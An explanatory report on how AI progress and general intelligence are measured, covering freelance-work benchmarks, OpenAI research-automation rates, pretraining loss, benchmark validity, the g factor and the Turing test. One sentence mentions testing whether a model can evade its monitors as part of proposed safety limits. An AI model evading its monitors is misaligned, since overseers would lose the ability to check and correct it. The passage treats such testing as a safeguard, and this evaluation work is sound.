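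The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including architecture, video, game development and 3D modelling. Each AI agent gets the original brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects.

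These results are all from 2025, so they don't cover the agents of late 2026. They are still useful for comparing the two tests, because the leading systems of autumn 2025 scored 47.6% on one and 2.5% on the other.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied a lot by type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

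### Why measures of work disagree

Much of the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from differences in their tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which typically take longer than GDPval's office-document tasks and often require software for images, sound or 3D design. One corrupted video file can make a whole project unacceptable, whereas a GDPval report with a weak paragraph may still win a comparison. Both tests could therefore be accurate and still produce scores that differ by a factor of 19.

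OpenAI's figure comes from tasks that its researchers chose to give to agents. The success rate will understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them. Comparing only tasks of two to four hours helps, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

A change in the mix of work can also move the average. If half of the tasks were training-run checks and half were inference coding, success rates of 79% and 25% would give an average of 52%. If checks rose to 80% of the tasks, the average would be 68%, even though the agents had not improved at either. The mix did change at OpenAI, whose September report, also called *Research acceleration*, found notable growth between January and August in agents' work on monitoring runs and technical help. This doesn't show that the mix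 explains the rise from 23% to 46%, but separate trends for each type of work would be better evidence than the average.

The September report also describes how OpenAI judged success at that time. An AI classifier read the record of the work, estimated how long a person would have needed, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can leave the overall success rate very uncertain. For example, if 40 out of 100 tasks were uncertain and the agents succeeded at 46% of the other 60, the success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

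Scores also depend on what "without help" means. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Counting those tasks as successes measures a researcher and an agent working together, so a measure of the agent alone would exclude them.

Agents may also have had more computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the time of the November report, both at list prices. A larger budget can buy more attempts and checking, so higher spending may explain part of the doubling. An employer willing to pay benefits either way, but the possible effect of spending makes the gain weaker evidence that the underlying model improved.

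Measures of output are even less direct evidence of ability. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company notes that its computing capacity had also grown. METR's *Notes* describe a similar problem at Anthropic, whose staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That gain is large but well below eightfold, because code is only one part of research.

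OpenAI points out that automation will also leave researchers spending a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and an agent takes over eight, AI can do 80% of the original job. But the employee now spends the whole day on the other two kinds of task, so a new survey of what employees do would find that AI can do none of it. An evaluator tracking Nilsson's share over decades therefore has to specify which year's jobs to count.

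### Discoveries in mathematics

New mathematical results avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The model can't have memorised the answer, because no one had solved the problem before. Lenient grading can't explain the result either, since GeekRadar reported that the main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result would have been extremely unlikely if AI had not become much better at mathematics.

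A mathematical discovery by a model is weaker evidence about its general ability than about its mathematical ability. Computers can check mathematical proofs, so developers can train models on an enormous number of them and reward the correct ones. A model could become much better at mathematics this way without improving as much at work that nobody can check automatically. A discovery may also depend on ideas the model took from elsewhere. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* raises this problem in its summary of a METR study of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Useful ideas may already be in an agent's training data, published code or papers, so it is hard to tell how much the agent contributed and how much it retrieved.

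According to the same summary, the public record includes only successful ideas and omits failed attempts by people or agents. This matters because one success in ten attempts is far more impressive than one in a thousand.

Suppose an old model has a 0.2% chance of solving any given open problem and a new model has a 2% chance. If a laboratory tries ten problems, the chance of at least one solution is 2% with the old model and 18% with the new one. An announcement that the laboratory has solved a problem is then about nine times as likely if the success rate is 2% than if it is 0.2%. If the laboratory tries 1,000 problems, the chances are 86% and almost 100%, so this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2 and the announcement is very weak evidence of the higher success rate.

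Selection weakens the evidence much less when the problem is famous. Many mathematicians had tried to settle the four-dimensional conjecture, and earlier models had not settled it, which suggests that an old model's chance of doing so was far below 0.2%. An unknown number of failures matters most for long lists of minor results, because a laboratory can choose its successes from thousands of obscure questions. A laboratory could remove doubt about selection by naming the problems and the budget in advance and publishing its failures with its successes.

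Progress can also be measured by counting discoveries over time. In August, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at public records of discoveries in mathematics, computer security and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. A sustained rise is harder to attribute to one lucky success. But the rate would also rise if laboratories spent more on the search, so it needs to be compared with the amount of computing used.

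### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the various methods of building AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict text, and to use the results in shared safety standards.

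Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

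Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or 0.77. Its perplexity is 2.15, which means that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

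GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Because these losses are logarithms, the gaps between them are larger than they look. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct next token is 37% at a loss of 0.99, 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69.

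Perplexity has several advantages as a measure of progress. It changes smoothly, while scores on a pass/fail test stay flat for long stretches near the top and bottom of the scale. An evaluator can calculate it on private text, which a model can't have memorised. It also reflects improvements in training efficiency, which the amount of computing power used does not. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took far less computing power to train than outsiders had estimated.

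### A faster fall in loss

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

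The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of test code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The post describes this as possible but doubtful.

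One possible artefact comes from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one divides it into 900. If two models predict the file equally well, each with a total loss of 900, the average loss per token is 0.90 with the old tokenizer and 1.00 with the new one, so the model with the new tokenizer looks worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, progress before 2026 was faster than the curve suggests and the later acceleration was smaller. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for both tokenizers, would remove the problem.

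If the acceleration reflects a rise in ability, other measures should accelerate too. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor the METR Capability Index, which Kinniment and colleagues also calculate from models' test results, shows a matching change. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use extra output, for example to reason at length before answering. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. Gains from lower loss and gains from better use of output may have dominated at different times and added up to a fairly steady trend.

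### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with his company's loss curve and several objections. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is not affected by the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

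| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet rise less, from 130 to 140, at nearly the same loss (prediction error). Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

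A large fall in pretraining loss is good evidence that pretraining has improved, because it would be unlikely otherwise. A flat loss curve is only weak evidence against progress, since capabilities can rise a long way without a fall in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Anyone relying on loss alone would have missed most of the progress of those years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, still considers loss a remarkably durable measure of progress, given how many benchmarks became obsolete in the meantime.

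Pachocki also wants developers to set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that such a limit would be easy to game and would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead combine a capability index, measured after all training, with experiments on whether a model can evade its monitors and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research.

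For now, nobody can use loss to rank OpenAI and Anthropic, because each measures it on its own text and in its own units. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, the fall in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had been steadier before. To compare levels, an outside organisation would have to choose a hidden text and score every model on it per character. The kind of text would matter, since a developer that trained mostly on code would do well on code and could do badly on everything else.

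## What a score can establish about general intelligence

Test scores, time horizons and pretraining loss can all show that one model is better than another at something. But to call a model generally intelligent, an evaluator has to generalize from a limited number of graded attempts to almost every kind of mental work.

### From attempts to general intelligence

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a single run on 55 hidden games. To conclude from this score that Astra is generally intelligent, an evaluator would first have to infer that it would do about as well on other games of the same kind. That inference assumes that the grader judged the attempts correctly, that the harness and budget suit the claim, and that there were enough games to rule out luck.

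The evaluator would then have to infer an ability from the score. ARC Prize designed the games to test whether a system can explore, work out how a game behaves, infer the goal and plan. Inferring these abilities from a high score assumes that a system needs them to score well. If a system could get the same score by practicing on thousands of similar games, the test would have low construct validity as a measure of the ability to explore unfamiliar games.

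Finally, the evaluator would have to infer general intelligence from that ability. The inference is sound if general intelligence consists only of the tested abilities, or if a system that has them reliably has the others too. The games contain no language, for example, so anyone who concludes from the score that Astra can follow a legal argument is assuming that a system with the tested ability also has that one.

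Confidence in the whole argument from a score to general intelligence is the product of the confidence in each step. Suppose an observer is 95% sure that the system would score about the same on similar games, 80% sure that such a score reflects the intended ability, and 40% sure that a system with this ability is generally intelligent. The observer should then be about 30% sure of the whole argument (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4). Repeating the test until the first figure reached 100% would raise the result only to 32%.

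### Whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers justify inferring an ability from a score. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

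| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) described contested concepts, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

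A poor choice of tasks can weaken even a well-defined test. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators. The contest's organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on these questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues consider the arithmetic test GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

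Designers can support a claim of construct validity by showing that the tasks cover every important part of the ability, or that scores predict performance outside the test. They can also show that scores correlate strongly with other tests of the same ability and more weakly with tests of different abilities.

The review measures what researchers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3 and GDPval.

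### The common factor in benchmark scores

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on nearly all others, which makes it hard to show that a benchmark measures one particular ability. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, underlies it.

Researchers measure the pattern by asking how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain. In the simplest method, if each pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the share is:

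share explained = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

People's scores on different mental tests typically have a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50. With five tests and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, one factor explains (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, of the variation. If the correlations were zero, the factor would explain only 20%, the same share as any single test.

Test scores correlate more strongly among language models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found an average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found a single dominant factor.

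| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| People, for comparison | – | – | 40–60% |

The three studies used different methods and tests, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, a model that beats another on one of these tests will probably beat it on the others. That makes an overall ranking meaningful, but it doesn't show that the models have general intelligence like a person's.

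One reason is that developers build each new model to improve on the last, so later models tend to do better on every test. When Krakauer removed this trend, the share explained by one factor fell from 90% to 77%. Models also differ enormously in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor tends to stand in for size, which has no parallel in human populations. But Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so size accounts for less than a third of the variation.

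What a score means also depends on which tests are used. Ilić and Gignac used 12 text-based tests, none of which measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. They therefore avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" for their factor, and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training.

Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models scored zero on long-term memory, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on the AGI Score, the memory scores wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything. One factor could explain 90% of the variation on the other tests even if every model lacked an essential ability.

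The common factor may also be getting weaker. In Krakauer's data, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising their models. But each group contained only seven models, and the average score rose from 59% in the first group to 80% in the second. Scores bunch together as they approach the maximum, which can weaken correlations without any specialisation. If the fall is real, a high score on one ability is becoming weaker evidence of other abilities.

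Even in people, the meaning of g remains disputed. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson countered that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores would correlate simply because tests share some of them. Psychologists can still use a short test to predict a person's other abilities, because a century of data supports the prediction. The data on language models cover only a few years, during which developers were training the models to do well on many of the tests.

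### The Turing test

Models have now reached the pass mark of the best-known test of machine intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the questioner that they are human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

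In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. In each round, a questioner chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some models received only basic instructions. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, writes very short replies and doesn't know much about the world. The results below come from 1,023 games.

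| System | Questioner chose the AI as the human | Questioner chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if questioners can't reliably tell it from a person. Both models passed with the persona, and questioners judged GPT-4.5 to be the human significantly more often than they did the real person. Even without the persona, both models met the lower standard set by Turing's prediction overall.

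The details of the result explain why few people took it as proof of intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without improving its reasoning. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable model that a good measure of intelligence would rank well above it.

The questioners in Jones and Bergen's Turing test mostly didn't test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some took ignorance as a sign of being human, and they were often right. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems. They add that a model can't win through stylistic tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

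The result is strong evidence for a narrower claim, that a model can pass for a person in a five-minute chat, which is what someone worried about online fraud needs to know. The game has high construct validity for that purpose but much less as a test of general intelligence.

### Block's objection

A longer conversation with expert questioners would be a harder test, but it wouldn't answer an objection that the philosopher Ned Block raised in 1981. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation possible within the time limit. It would pass the test by looking up each reply, although nobody would call it intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

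Nobody could build such a machine for more than a short conversation. If the questioner could send any of 1,000 messages at each turn, the machine would need a trillion replies for the fourth turn and 10^120 for the fortieth, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, replies that the size doesn't matter. In his view, the example shows that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour, and language models show that such a system can be much smaller. But his claim about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

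Block's example refutes a definition of intelligence as good behaviour, but behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence. A lookup table works only in situations that someone foresaw. The replay program for ARC-AGI-3's public games is a small lookup table, and it would be useless on the hidden games. Success at tasks that nobody could have prepared for is therefore good evidence that a system is not using a lookup table, though it does not show what the system does instead.

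### A test based on work

The computer scientist Andrew Ng has proposed a version of the Turing test that replaces conversation with work. He argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the original test rewards the wrong skills. For example, in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

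In Ng's test, a judge designs a multi-day work assignment, and either an AI system or a skilled professional carries it out on a computer with internet access. The judge might train the worker as a call-centre operator, then have them take calls and give them feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Neither the AI nor the professional knows the assignment in advance, so developers can't prepare for it as they can for a fixed benchmark.

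Ng's test also requires the system to learn on the job, which most benchmarks don't. But one assignment is a very small sample of human work, and Ng doesn't specify how many a system must complete. A system that could do 80% of jobs would have a 51% chance of passing all three of three randomly chosen assignments. A judge would need 14 assignments to bring that chance below 5%. Such a test would be expensive, because each assignment would take several days and require a skilled professional for comparison.

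### Whether the evidence is already sufficient

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in Nature, argues that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. Johnson's article for the University of California describes the three levels of evidence the commentary uses. The lowest is basic literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that leading models had reached the first two.

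Chen and colleagues mainly argue that people should judge machines as they judge one another. We conclude that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and often on much weaker evidence than models now provide. Chen and colleagues don't require a system to be perfect, master every task, set its own goals or have a body. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

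The strongest reply is that we know more about other people than their behaviour. We can judge a stranger from a short conversation because we already know that the stranger is human and that people who have some abilities usually have the others. Maudlin argues that a system's origin counts as evidence, just as a shopper should look harder at fruit after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics on the AGI Score and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. Chen and colleagues can answer that they rely on results from many fields, which are much better evidence than a conversation, but those results don't show whether a system has the abilities that nobody has tested.

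Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, questions the breadth of their definition. He notes that they first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They later dismiss the demand for physical abilities as biased towards humans, although their own definition refers to humans.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are different from real-world flexibility. Their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, applies the same objection to correct solutions of open mathematical problems. Their objection is a good reason to test systems in unfamiliar settings, but it would be weaker if systems did well there too.

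Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that the known mechanism of a language model, statistical prediction of the next token, fully explains its behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. He would want evidence of behaviour that the mechanism alone can't explain. But a machine's mechanism always explains what it does, so no machine could meet this standard, whatever its test results. Knowing how developers train a model also doesn't reveal what the model has learned. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature commentary, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

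### When a high score is not enough

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It designs its tests to find a remaining gap between people and AI. A low score is meant to reveal such a gap, while a high score shows only that one particular gap has closed. Critics could object that no result will ever satisfy the designers if they respond to every success with a harder test.

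The complaint is unfair in one respect, because ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". But it is right that the search for gaps has a weakness. The search ends when nobody can find a task that people learn easily and AI doesn't, and whether anyone finds one depends on how hard they look. The designers could make the search more informative by announcing in advance how many new kinds of test a system would have to pass, without preparation, when the tests are first released, before they accepted that the gap had closed.

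Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about a system, even if it reached the 99th percentile of people on all ten cognitive faculties they list. Their reason is that no practical sample of people can capture everything humans can do. They also want a system to be tested separately on the work it will actually do.

Burnell and colleagues treat reaching the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as evidence that a system can match almost anyone at almost anything. That is a stronger claim than general intelligence, and extra scrutiny makes sense because the ten tests could share a flaw. If they all used short tasks on a screen, for example, excellent results would reveal little about work that takes months. The best objection to this caution is that hardly anyone would reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, yet most people count as generally intelligent.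 This would be decisive if Burnell and colleagues had made the 99th percentile a minimum requirement for general intelligence, but they use it to support the stronger claim.

### Doing without a threshold

Some researchers don't think there is a single threshold for AI to cross. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist, and she points out that some abilities conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the rapid changes in their minds also make them poor long-term planners. Krakauer would rather describe the many dimensions along which people, animals and machines differ than search for AGI. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that benchmarks can't stand in for intelligence because researchers don't agree enough about what it is. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the Nature commentary, criticizes the question itself.

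Chen and colleagues agree that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but reply that a concept can have clear cases without a sharp boundary. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates. This is a good defence of the term, but it doesn't show whether a language model has general intelligence. They also don't answer Gopnik's view that general intelligence doesn't exist, which they set aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

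Laws and contracts sometimes need a threshold, even an arbitrary one. A voting age, for example, is useful even though nobody's judgement changes overnight. But a threshold works only if people can agree on what it measures, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation couldn't possibly fit every definition of AGI. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by naming the abilities that concern them, such as breaking into computer systems without human help, and setting a separate limit for each.
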